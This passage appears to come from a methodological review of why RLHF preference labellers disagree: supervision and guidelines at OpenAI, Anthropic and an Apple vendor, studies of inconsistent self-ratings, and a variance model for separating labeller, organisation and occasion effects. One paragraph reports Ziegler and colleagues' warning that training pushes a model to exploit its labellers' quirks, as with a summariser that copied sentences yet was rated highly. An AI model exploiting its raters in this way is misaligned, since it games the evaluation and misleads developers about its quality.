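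|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy stories | Through the vendor, with short rules and examples | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Through the vendor, with short rules and examples | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Close collaboration | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| *WebGPT* | Paid trial, video, detailed instructions and about 100 shared test tasks | 74% | 50% | 0.48 |
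| Bai and colleagues | Wide freedom, no selection for agreement | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

The two closely supervised projects have about twice the kappa of the others, or more. The task itself doesn't seem to explain the low figures from 2019, because the researchers on that project agreed with one another 62% of the time on stories and 61% on summaries, a kappa of nearly 0.5, and their labellers fell well short of that level. A year later, the labellers on *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

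This comparison between organisations' routines bears directly on the view and supports it, but it covers only a few projects, which differed in much besides supervision. The 2020 figure leaves out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which raises agreement. Anthropic's conversations covered deliberately harmful topics. The 2019 figures are uncertain by about five percentage points either way, and that paper's main text gives 38% and 46% where its appendix gives 44% and 38%. Closer supervision may also have raised agreement mainly by removing careless labellers, rather than by passing on a particular standard.

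### What InstructGPT's held-out labellers can show

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge their own influence on the model, writing that "We are aligning to our preferences" and by extension to OpenAI's. They add that the labellers' choices depended on the instructions, on being paid, and on who was paying them. The customers who supplied the prompts also influenced the model. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how much each party contributed, and they call for more research on the effect of different instructions.

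The 19 labellers who answered a survey held ten nationalities, most often Filipino or Bangladeshi. The team still agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives the view some support, but nobody measured how often the same people would have agreed without OpenAI's rules.

The researchers used the unscreened labellers from the same vendors to test whether the model suited other people. These held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the original team did. Shared guidelines could explain this, and so could recruitment from the same pool. But ordinary human taste is enough to explain it, because GPT-3 was often plainly worse. In one example the researchers chose, a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and InstructGPT wrote the story while GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments.

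The held-out labellers also agreed with one another more often than the screened team did, 77.3% of the time against 72.6%, a gap larger than the margins of error. These figures don't support the idea that the screening test made InstructGPT's labellers more uniform. OpenAI may have selected people who were unusually alert to sensitive content and so found more to disagree about. The two groups may also have judged different responses, since the held-out group produced no training data.

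The researchers also divided their labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in the four training groups and 69.6% of the choices of labellers in the group left out. Most of what a model learned from one set of labellers therefore also applied to the others.

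The test is too easy to show that the labellers were applying a common standard. A reward model learns something like the average preference of the people in its training data. If the researchers split a team of about 40 at random, the average for 32 people should be close to the average for the other eight, even if individuals within each group differ sharply and always will. The held-out fifth also apparently came from the same screened team. Labellers at another company, with other guidelines, would have made a much harder test.

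Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it. High ratings from those labellers show that the model has learned to produce what they reward, which may not be what the developer cares about, and training pushes the model to exploit any quirks in how they work. The labellers for their own summariser, for example, rated it above human writers even though it copied sentences. Hiring a second group, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, only partly solves the problem if both groups come from the same vendors and share those vendors' habits.

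### Fieldwork at labelling companies and a leaked set of guidelines

Developers describe labelling from the employer's side, but Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) observed the work directly for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. They spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed annotators, managers and engineers in 24 sessions. Both companies recruited from poor and vulnerable groups. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 people, most of them young and from very poor neighbourhoods. The annotators labelled images, so the study contains no preference labels.

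Earlier research had looked for the source of biased labels mainly in the annotators' own outlook. Miceli and colleagues concluded that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators mattered a great deal. Clients turned their needs into categories and instructions, which reached the annotators through the hierarchy. The people involved mostly treated the categories as a technical matter rather than somebody's choice. If the same happens with preference labels, a labeller may take the client's criteria as what "better" means at work, without feeling that she is setting her own view aside.

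The choice of companies makes this a favourable case for the view. Miceli and colleagues looked for firms with traditional hierarchies, where they expected to trace decisions to particular people. They also expected conflicts over power to be more visible among vulnerable workers. A freelancer working from home may have much less contact with a boss. Fieldwork can also trace where a category came from without establishing how often annotators would have chosen a different one.

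Journalists obtained a more recent set of guidelines in 2025. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* describes Politico's claim that Apple revised its rules on diversity programmes, vaccines, elections and Donald Trump after Trump's election. The rules were for people who evaluate responses from Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI system. According to AppleInsider, about 200 people did this work for Transperfect, a subcontractor in Barcelona, and the disputed version dates from March 2025. MobileSyrup (2025) says that the new version called for more care with several of these topics.

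Apple and Transperfect both denied a change of policy, but AppleInsider notes that they did not deny updating the guidelines regularly. According to the German site Apfelpatient, Transperfect said it may adjust them up to 70 times a year. At that rate, the guidelines would change more than once a week, and labels made in January and June could follow noticeably different standards.

The labellers' opinions about vaccines presumably did not change in March 2025, so a shift in their labels that month would have been good evidence that guidelines influence labels. But Apple has not published the labels. The leak is evidence that the company revised its instructions, but it does not show whether anyone's judgments changed as a result.

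### Whose judgment the labeller is supposed to give

Whether a company ought to control its labellers this closely depends on why it hired them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, labellers stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The right answer to the car-keys question is then the one the designers would give, and they can overrule a labeller whenever they disagree with her.

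In the evidence role, labellers tell designers something the designers do not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a driving assessment is likely to reveal a problem, in which case the designers should look for labellers with relevant expertise. It may also be what a community thinks, such as whether most families would find Response A too harsh, and for that the designers need a pool of labellers that resembles the community.

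Authority goes further by treating labellers as a kind of small legislature, with a right to settle the question because they represent the public. Coyne thinks they can have this standing only if the developer selects a representative group and agrees to accept its decisions. The developer can't then remove labellers for disagreeing with its researchers, since this would destroy the independence their authority depends on.

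Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because of the 75% cutoffs, and Anthropic's less restrictive 2022 project mostly as evidence. For a developer that wants extension, labels that closely follow its guidelines are a success. It is a problem when the developer selects and corrects labellers to match its own policy and then presents the result as what people prefer. Coyne warns that the labellers can then seem responsible for the model's behaviour, although the developer made the important decisions.

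He also suggests that companies may cause disagreement by leaving the labeller's role unclear. InstructGPT's guidelines required labellers to ensure that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not specify by whose standards. On the car-keys question, one labeller might consider what OpenAI would want, another what she herself believes, and a third what most people would say. They could choose different responses even if they held the same values and read every rule the same way. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why agreement is often low, in which case some disagreement that looks personal comes from the organisation's unclear instructions.

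Coyne offers no data for this, and the little that exists suggests otherwise. All 19 of the InstructGPT labellers who answered the survey said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and 11 of them strongly agreed. But answering was voluntary, and only about half of the team did. Coyne also allows that labellers might be unable to put the problem into words, and labellers who had each settled on a different role without noticing would all find the instructions clear. A developer could test this by giving the same items to two similar groups and telling only one of them whose judgment to give. If Coyne is right, the labellers in that group should agree with each other more often than those in the other group.

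## The view that many labels express no settled preference

The first two views assume that a labeller who judged the car-keys question had a reason for her choice and would choose the same way next month. A third view holds that many labellers have no such reason and might choose differently on another day.

The evidence so far has compared different people. To test the third view, researchers have to measure self-agreement, which is how often one person gives the same item the same label on two occasions. If every labeller had a settled preference and recorded it carefully, self-agreement would be close to 100%, however much labellers disagreed with one another. If all labellers wavered in the same way, each would agree with herself only as often as with a colleague.

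### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The idea comes from survey research. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports his finding that answers on several issues were only weakly correlated, and that many respondents seemed to answer almost at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, which people without an opinion give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later work found that the spread of answers changes greatly when a survey offers "I don't know", an option that many preference forms lack.

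A weak correlation between people's first and second answers doesn't prove that they have no opinion. Someone with a firm view can answer a vague question differently the second time because she understood it differently.

Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes a less extreme case, in which people have relevant concerns but form a preference only when asked. Their answer then depends on what the question brings to mind. Describing a treatment as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate" changes people's choices, although the two mean the same. People may also choose A over B but then give B the higher numerical score. A labeller might tell the family to take away the father's keys if she has just read about a fatal crash, but not if she has just visited her own lonely father.

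Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish weak preferences from non-attitudes. A labeller who would pick A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, and they accept that a developer can reasonably train on it. A non-attitude contains no information about what the labeller values.

They add a third problem, which is that labellers can interpret the same word differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. On the car-keys question, the second labeller might always choose the gentler response, and the third might always choose the one with a plan for taking the keys. Each would be consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem. This disagreement fits the third view poorly, because both labellers have settled preferences. A clearer definition in the guidelines might remove it.

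### Similar items with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from many countries talked to language models about subjects they chose. Up to four models responded to each opening prompt, and participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, without any responses to the prompts. Neither study used pairwise comparisons.

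Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), and in PluriHarms 240 of 673 were (35.7%). The median rate per labeller was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They conclude that inconsistency is routine and not the fault of a few unreliable people.

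The two PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. A few unusually consistent people with many pairs can pull a pooled rate below the median, but the paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all pairs. If only 19.9% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by about 59 points on average, yet the exact repeats among them differed by only 35.

A possible explanation is in an appendix, which repeats the analysis with the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The median of 56.4% probably comes from this larger pool. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, and four responses to each opening prompt would give about 48,000 pairs, so the larger pool may consist mostly of different responses to the same prompt. Scoring those responses differently is not inconsistent, since the participants' task was to say which were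 better. Even in the smaller pool, only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. Neither percentage is therefore a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Li and colleagues used a language model to write variants of each prompt at 11 levels of harm, so two similar prompts may differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of their seven prompt pairs differed in harm. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the labeller gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as the researchers thought she should.

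### Forty-four repeated responses

Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 44 matched exactly in prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues read these and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
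| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that people sometimes give identical text very different scores, but not how often. The researchers selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores.

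The repeats may not all come from separate occasions either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two responses from the same model side by side. If the user had only said thank you, the model could easily have produced the same reply twice. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which a participant would record by leaving a slider alone if it started in the middle. Repeats from different conversations were probably close together in time, because the whole task took 70 minutes on average. The context could also have changed. A plain greeting may deserve a higher score beside three worse ones than beside three better ones.

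The categories rest on the researchers' interpretation. They classed the greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain such different scores. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, fell into that category, and the researchers present this as support for their scheme. But they used content, among other things, to assign the categories, so a strong association between the two was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same in the data.

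Even if the classification is correct, it gives little support to the researchers' larger claim that missing preferences are common on the value-laden questions that matter most in training. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The non-attitudes were all about greetings, thanks and facts, where a developer has little need to know anyone's values.

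### Two wordings of one request

PluriHarms offers a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the seven prompt pairs to be the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5.0% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22.2% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24.2% for two requests to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor.

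The most striking case came from the reactor prompts, where one labeller gave one wording 100 and the other 0. But labellers as a group also rated the first wording about 15 points higher. It mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power output, so they may have seen a real difference in danger or reacted to the wording in the same way. The app questions are better evidence that individual labellers' ratings are unstable. The two wordings had almost equal average ratings, 48 and 49, yet more than a fifth of labellers changed their rating by over 30 points, some up and some down.

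In a supplementary survey of 15 participants, two (about 13%) rated equivalent content at least 15 points apart.

### Consistency and harsher ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency changes the verdicts a developer would train on. They gave each PluriHarms labeller an inconsistency ratio, which compares the variance of her ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variance in random sets of her ratings:

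inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same size

A ratio near 1 means a labeller's ratings within a theme are as scattered as her ratings in general. Most labellers scored below 1. Labellers with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). The half with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half.

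But the ratio measures variation across different prompts, and no labeller rated the same prompt twice. A labeller who sensibly gives 20 to a question about preventing self-injury and 95 to a request that encourages self-injury gets a higher ratio as a result.

The ends of the scale may also produce part of the correlation. Suppose a lenient labeller rates four prompts about child harm 60, 70, 80 and 90. A harsher labeller sees the same differences between the prompts and would rate everything 40 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so she gives all four prompts 100. Her variance within the theme is zero, so as long as her ratings vary on other themes, her ratio is zero and she looks perfectly consistent. Dividing by her general variance doesn't correct this. The bottom of the scale could have the opposite effect by making very lenient labellers look consistent, so the size and direction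 of the distortion depend on where most ratings fall. A simulation with labellers who differ only in harshness could estimate this distortion.

According to the main text, removing inconsistent labellers reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For the analysis in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five labellers at random and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure.

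The filter removed half of the annotators, although the paper's closing discussion describes this as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators". Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen borderline prompts, on which a new draw of five people can change the verdict by chance. The paper reports no comparison with a randomly chosen half. The filter would raise the average rating by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 that the abstract implies, because 13.2 is the gap between the two halves.

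The more consistent half of the raters also judged more harshly, so some verdicts would have changed even if everyone's ratings had been perfectly stable. A developer who used this filter to remove noise might unknowingly remove people with a more permissive view of harm.

Labellers' traits explained little of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues tested age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures, and none had more than a small effect. On their measure, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variance in inconsistency as differences between labellers. The researchers conclude that a company could not solve the inconsistency by screening out certain kinds of people.

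### Inattention and better statistical models

Carelessness is the simplest explanation for a labeller who scores the same greeting 10 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. This counts against the idea that the inconsistency comes from a few people who never paid attention, but it doesn't rule out ordinary lapses. Anyone can lapse during an hour of rating, especially on dull items such as greetings, and a labeller who didn't read the reply would leave the same scores as one with no preference.

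They also consider the objection that statisticians can already handle unstable labels, for instance with a reliability figure for each labeller. They answer that the four categories need different remedies. A developer should drop non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences on the spot, repair the form or screen labellers where the measurement failed, and train on what remains. She can't choose among these remedies from a single noise figure. This is a good argument for collecting repeated labels, but applying the remedies requires a reliable way to sort labels into the categories, and the researchers had to rely on their own reading to sort the 44 PRISM cases.

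They also answer that the noise is biased towards permissive verdicts, so averaging over more labellers would not remove it. This claim depends on the correlation with harshness, which may partly come from the scale. Averaging removes wavering that differs from person to person, but not the effect of a wording that influences most people in the same direction, as the reactor prompts may have done.

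### The same students in two formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) collected judgements closer to ordinary preference labels. They recruited 33 graduate students in computer science to judge 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two students judged each item in two formats at different times. In one, they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose A, B or no preference. The students had an hour of training, but the researchers left "quality" undefined to allow personal interpretations.

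Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the formats by converting the separate scores into preferences. A student's preferences in the two formats matched 60% of the time, only slightly more often than the preferences of two different students in the comparison format, which matched 59% of the time.

The difference is larger when measured by kappa, which was 0.50 for the same student across formats and 0.40 for two students in the comparison format. This version of kappa penalises opposite preferences most, and the same student favoured opposite responses in the two formats on 12% of items, while two students comparing the same responses favoured opposite ones on 19%.

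The change of format may itself alter a student's answer, though, since Slovic's work suggests that people can prefer one option in a direct choice and give the other a higher score. The formats also produce different numbers of ties, which affects the match rate. A fairer baseline would compare one student's choice with another student's scores for the same item, but Dsouza and Kovatchev do not report that comparison.

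Their other result is stronger evidence against the view that labellers disagree because of lasting values. The same two students judged each item in both formats, so a lasting difference between them should have divided them both times. But the size of their disagreement over an item in one format barely predicted its size in the other, with a correlation of 0.2, and the items with the largest disagreements overlapped by only about 25%.

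Some of this mismatch comes from how the researchers measured disagreement. Suppose one student scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 2 and 1. Their scores differ by three points on each response, but both students prefer the first, so they disagree when rating and agree when choosing. Having only two labels per item also makes the measure noisy, which lowers the correlation further. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. Students who wavered would produce much the same result, and only a second round of labelling in the same format could distinguish these explanations.

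### The same question two weeks later

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of repeat test on four other labelling tasks. Sixteen US crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each task, then labelled them again two weeks later. The table compares how often two workers gave the same label with how often one worker gave the same label both times.

| Task | Two workers agree | One worker repeats her label |
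|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word such as "it" refer to anything? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Workers disagreed with each other on a third of the labels and with their own earlier labels on about a quarter. Much of the apparent disagreement between people therefore also appears within a single person. Individual workers' self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so no worker was especially unstable or especially reliable. Abercrombie and other researchers found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%, in a separate study of hate speech over a similar period.

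Workers were more consistent with themselves than with each other by six percentage points on offensive language, and by 14 points on whether one sentence follows from another, which is a question of logic and meaning. If personal values were the main cause of disagreement, the gap on offensive language should have been large.

The researchers had chosen items on which earlier labellers disagreed, so self-agreement on ordinary items is probably higher. Only 30 people started, and nearly half dropped out. Some workers may have been careless. None of the tasks involved choosing between two chatbot responses.

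Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to sort items. An item would be considered subjective if workers disagreed with each other but were consistent with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they were also inconsistent with themselves. Two postdoctoral researchers then read the items and judged which were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their judgments were not significantly related to the agreement rates, and they often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of only 0.02 on one task. Experts may be no better than labellers at telling from the text why people disagree. This is also a reason to be cautious about lists of causes that researchers draw up by reading items.

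Few studies report how often labellers agree with themselves when they label the same item twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of research on language processing and found 56 relevant papers among more than 80,000. Two of these varied the time between the first and second label, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew. When labellers repeat an item immediately, their consistency partly depends on whether they remember their first answer.

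Measuring self-agreement need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each labeller's items, preferably in another session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

A developer's own labellers may not do as badly as the people in these studies, most of whom had little guidance. Kirk and colleagues gave no definition of a good response, Li and colleagues gave one example for each end of the scale and otherwise asked people to use their own values, and the students had to decide for themselves what "quality" meant. A labeller with detailed guidelines can look up the same rule twice and give the same answer, even if she has no opinion of her own. High self-agreement at a labelling company could reflect the company's rules as easily as its workers' preferences.

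## How to separate the labeller, the guidelines and the organisation

Everyone who labels for one project works under the same guidelines, so labels from that project alone cannot show how strongly the guidelines shape them. Suppose nine of ten labellers choose Response B for the woman whose father won't stop driving. They may be following a rule against making personal decisions for users, or they may believe that the family should decide, regardless of the rules. The tenth labeller's dissent doesn't show what the other nine would have chosen under a different rule.

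Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They warn that labellers can agree because they all follow an ambiguous instruction the same way or share a mistaken assumption. Low agreement may come from hard items, unclear guidelines or unqualified labellers. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, point out that a researcher can't blame any one of these without first isolating the others.

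### Four parts of a preference score

Suppose labellers give each item a signed score, from +2 if Response A is much better to −2 if Response B is much better. A researcher can treat each score as a sum of four parts:

score = item + item × organisation + item × labeller + occasion

The item part is the lean towards A or B that labellers share across all organisations. The item-by-organisation part is a further lean that colleagues share on that item, perhaps because their guidelines cover it. The item-by-labeller part is how one person consistently differs from her colleagues on that item. The occasion part is whatever changes when the same person judges the same item again, including slips. The multiplication signs mark interactions, which are effects that depend on a particular combination, such as one labeller with one item.

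The sum has no term for the labeller alone. A harsh labeller who rates single responses gives them all low scores, but when she compares two responses, marking one down means marking the other up. If the left-right order is random, her average preference for the left-hand response shows only a habit of favouring one side. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read the responses they compare, tested for such a habit and found none.

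A liking for short answers also cancels out in a labeller's average, because it raises her score when A is shorter and lowers it when B is. It shows up only in the interaction between labeller and item. The same is true of a strong regard for old people's independence. Even with ratings, averages are a poor guide to taste. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes that a participant's average may reflect her opinions or just how she uses the scale, and infers personal taste only from the interaction.

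The method comes from generalisability theory, which psychologists developed to estimate how much of the variation in test scores is due to the people tested, the questions, the examiners and the day. Researchers now use it on AI systems too. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate school lessons and found that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in the models' errors.

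Generalisability theory also explains why researchers need repeated labels. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had only one score for each combination of patient, model and other conditions, so it could not separate the most complex interaction from random error. The same applies to preference labels when no labeller judges an item twice. Repeats can change the result greatly. When *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) analysed college students' opinions over several occasions, 41% of the variance among white students lay in the interaction of person, question and occasion.

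### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a similar division in *Noise* (2021), their book on unwanted variation in professional judgments such as judges' sentences and insurers' premiums. Sibony gave McKinsey Quarterly the example of performance reviews. Some managers are more generous than others, which is level noise. A manager may be in a better mood on one day than another, which is occasion noise. Managers also respond in their own ways to particular employees, which is pattern noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), a paper on radiation oncology, gives the book's equation:

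system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise here includes occasion noise. In comparisons with a random order, the only level noise left is a labeller's habit of favouring one position, and the item-by-labeller part is the stable portion of pattern noise. Calling this portion noise assumes that nobody wants it, but a developer that hired labellers for their own views would want to keep it and remove only the occasion noise.

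These terms need care when applied to labels. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, collected labels on questions such as whether a sentence is plausible. Their first formula for pattern noise uses the spread of the prompts' average labels. This picks up real differences between the sentences, so the formula gives 0.49 even when everyone agrees that 60 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. They therefore proposed a second formula, which uses the spread of the prompts' standard deviations, but it would give zero if every sentence divided the annotators equally. Neither formula tests whether a person departs from the others in the same way on a second occasion, and Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge that occasion noise is hard to isolate, especially in crowdsourced data.

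### A worked example

Variance measures how widely scores spread, and the variances of independent parts add. Suppose the variance is 1.0 for the item part, 0.2 for item by organisation, 0.3 for item by labeller and 0.5 for occasion, for a total of 2.0. The correlation between two sets of scores for the same items is the variance of the parts they share divided by the total variance.

| Who judges the items | Parts in common | Correlation |
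|---|---|---|
| The same labeller twice | Item, item by organisation, item by labeller | 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75 |
| Two labellers in one organisation | Item, item by organisation | 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.60 |
| Two labellers in different organisations | Item | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |

The same labeller's two sets of scores correlate at 0.75 rather than 1, so the occasion accounts for 25% of the variance. The drop from 0.75 to 0.60 means the person accounts for 15%, and the drop from 0.60 to 0.50 means the organisation accounts for 10%. The items account for the remaining 50%.

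A single agreement figure from one pool of labellers cannot separate the organisation's part from the item's. The figure would be 0.60 whether the organisation's part were 1.0 and the item's 0.2, or the organisation's part were 0 and the item's 1.2. When all the labellers belong to one organisation, a lean that only they share cannot be distinguished from a property of the item.

Hiring more labellers from the same organisation makes the organisation's effect harder to detect. Averaging ten people's scores cuts the combined labeller and occasion parts from 0.8 to 0.08 but leaves the organisation's part at 0.2. The averages of two such groups would correlate at 1.2 / 1.28, or 0.94, if both came from one organisation, but at only 1.0 / 1.28, or 0.78, if they came from different ones. OpenAI's test of InstructGPT on a second group of labellers has this weakness because that group came from the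 same vendors as the first.

The differences look smaller when labellers record only which response won. If the underlying scores follow a normal distribution and neither side is favoured overall, correlations of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50 correspond to agreement rates of about 77%, 70% and 67%. The organisation's effect is then less than four percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly 2,300 independent pairs of labels from the same organisation and as many from different organisations. To estimate the variances from such labels, the researcher would also have to assume that a continuous leaning lies behind each choice, as Chew and colleagues do.

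### What the three views predict

Each view expects a different pattern in the three correlations. The figures below are invented, and the correlation within an organisation is 0.60 throughout.

| View | Same labeller twice | Two labellers, one organisation | Two labellers, different organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and tastes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Guidelines and routines | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
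| No settled preference | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

If lasting values and tastes cause most disagreement, a labeller agrees much less with her colleagues than with her own earlier labels. If guidelines and routines cause most of it, labellers agree much less with people at other organisations than with their own colleagues. If most labellers have no settled preference, neither difference is large.

Comparing how closely people's ratings match their own earlier ratings and other people's can show how much a judgment depends on private taste. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings but at 0.37 with other people's. For gender, the figures were 0.87 and 0.79, so judgments of dominance depended much more on private taste than judgments of gender did.

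With preference labels, this gap can also include a labeller's own reading of "helpful", or medical knowledge that her colleagues lack. The three correlations can show that a difference between labellers lasts, but a researcher needs separate information about them to find out what the difference consists of.

### Hiring, screening, memory and working conditions

Organisations differ in whom they hire as well as in their guidelines, and the item-by-organisation part includes the effects of both. Differences between the people can be large. In a study by Wong and colleagues, labellers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same platform and forms to mark the emotions they saw on people's faces in the same videos. For "contentment", kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two cities, which is about chance level. If the two teams had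 also followed different guidelines, a researcher could easily have attributed the whole difference to the guidelines.

For "sadness", kappa was 0.51 within Mexico City, 0.52 within Budapest and 0.47 between the two cities, so labellers agreed almost as much across the cities as within them. But low agreement between pools doesn't always mean that the pools differ. For "awe", kappa was only 0.08 between the cities, but it was also only about 0.12 within each. Wong and colleagues therefore divide the kappa between pools by the geometric mean of the kappas within them, which gives 0.91 for sadness and 0.69 for awe.

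Screening can also make differences in personal values show up in the item-by-organisation part, for instance if one vendor rejects candidates who put an old man's independence above road safety and another rejects those who put road safety first.

How many dissenters a screening test removes depends on its content. *HREF* (2024), which compares human and automatic judgments of responses, required labellers to get nine out of ten easy comparisons right, a test more likely to remove careless people than dissenters. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) invited back only the most accurate 8% of its crowdworkers, and agreement was much higher in the next round. But the researchers also gave those workers feedback and offered $100 bonuses to the best quarter, so selection may not be why agreement rose.

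A labeller who repeats a comparison may remember her first answer and give it again, which makes the occasion part look too small and the personal part too large. There is no known measurement of this effect in preference labels. A longer interval reduces the risk but gives the guidelines time to change, and a labeller who correctly applies a new rule will then look inconsistent. Labellers often change their answers even over a short interval. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days chose the same side 68% of the time.

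Studies of visual taste use a partial safeguard. The statistical model in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* has separate terms for first and repeat viewings of an image. These terms can absorb a general drift in ratings between viewings, but they would not reveal that someone had remembered a particular answer.

Colleagues may also share a temporary state of mind. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that stressful or distressing work could shift many labellers' preferences in the same direction, for instance when people move between moderating harmful content and comparing responses. This would be an occasion effect, but it would look like an effect of the organisation because a whole office shared it. They have no data on this yet.

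### An experiment that could decide

To separate the effects of guidelines from those of hiring, a researcher could recruit labellers through several vendors and randomly assign each vendor's labellers to one of two sets of guidelines. Before seeing any guidelines, the labellers would answer questions about their values, including how they weigh safety against independence. They would then all judge the same items in random order. Two weeks later, they would judge some of the items again, without having been told in advance that any would be repeated.

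The two sets of guidelines should conflict on some items. For the car-keys question, one set could require a direct answer and the other could require labellers to leave personal decisions to the user. Other items should fall under a rule that both sets share, or under no rule. If the two groups also differed on items that no rule covers, labellers would probably be inferring a general attitude from the rest of their guidelines.

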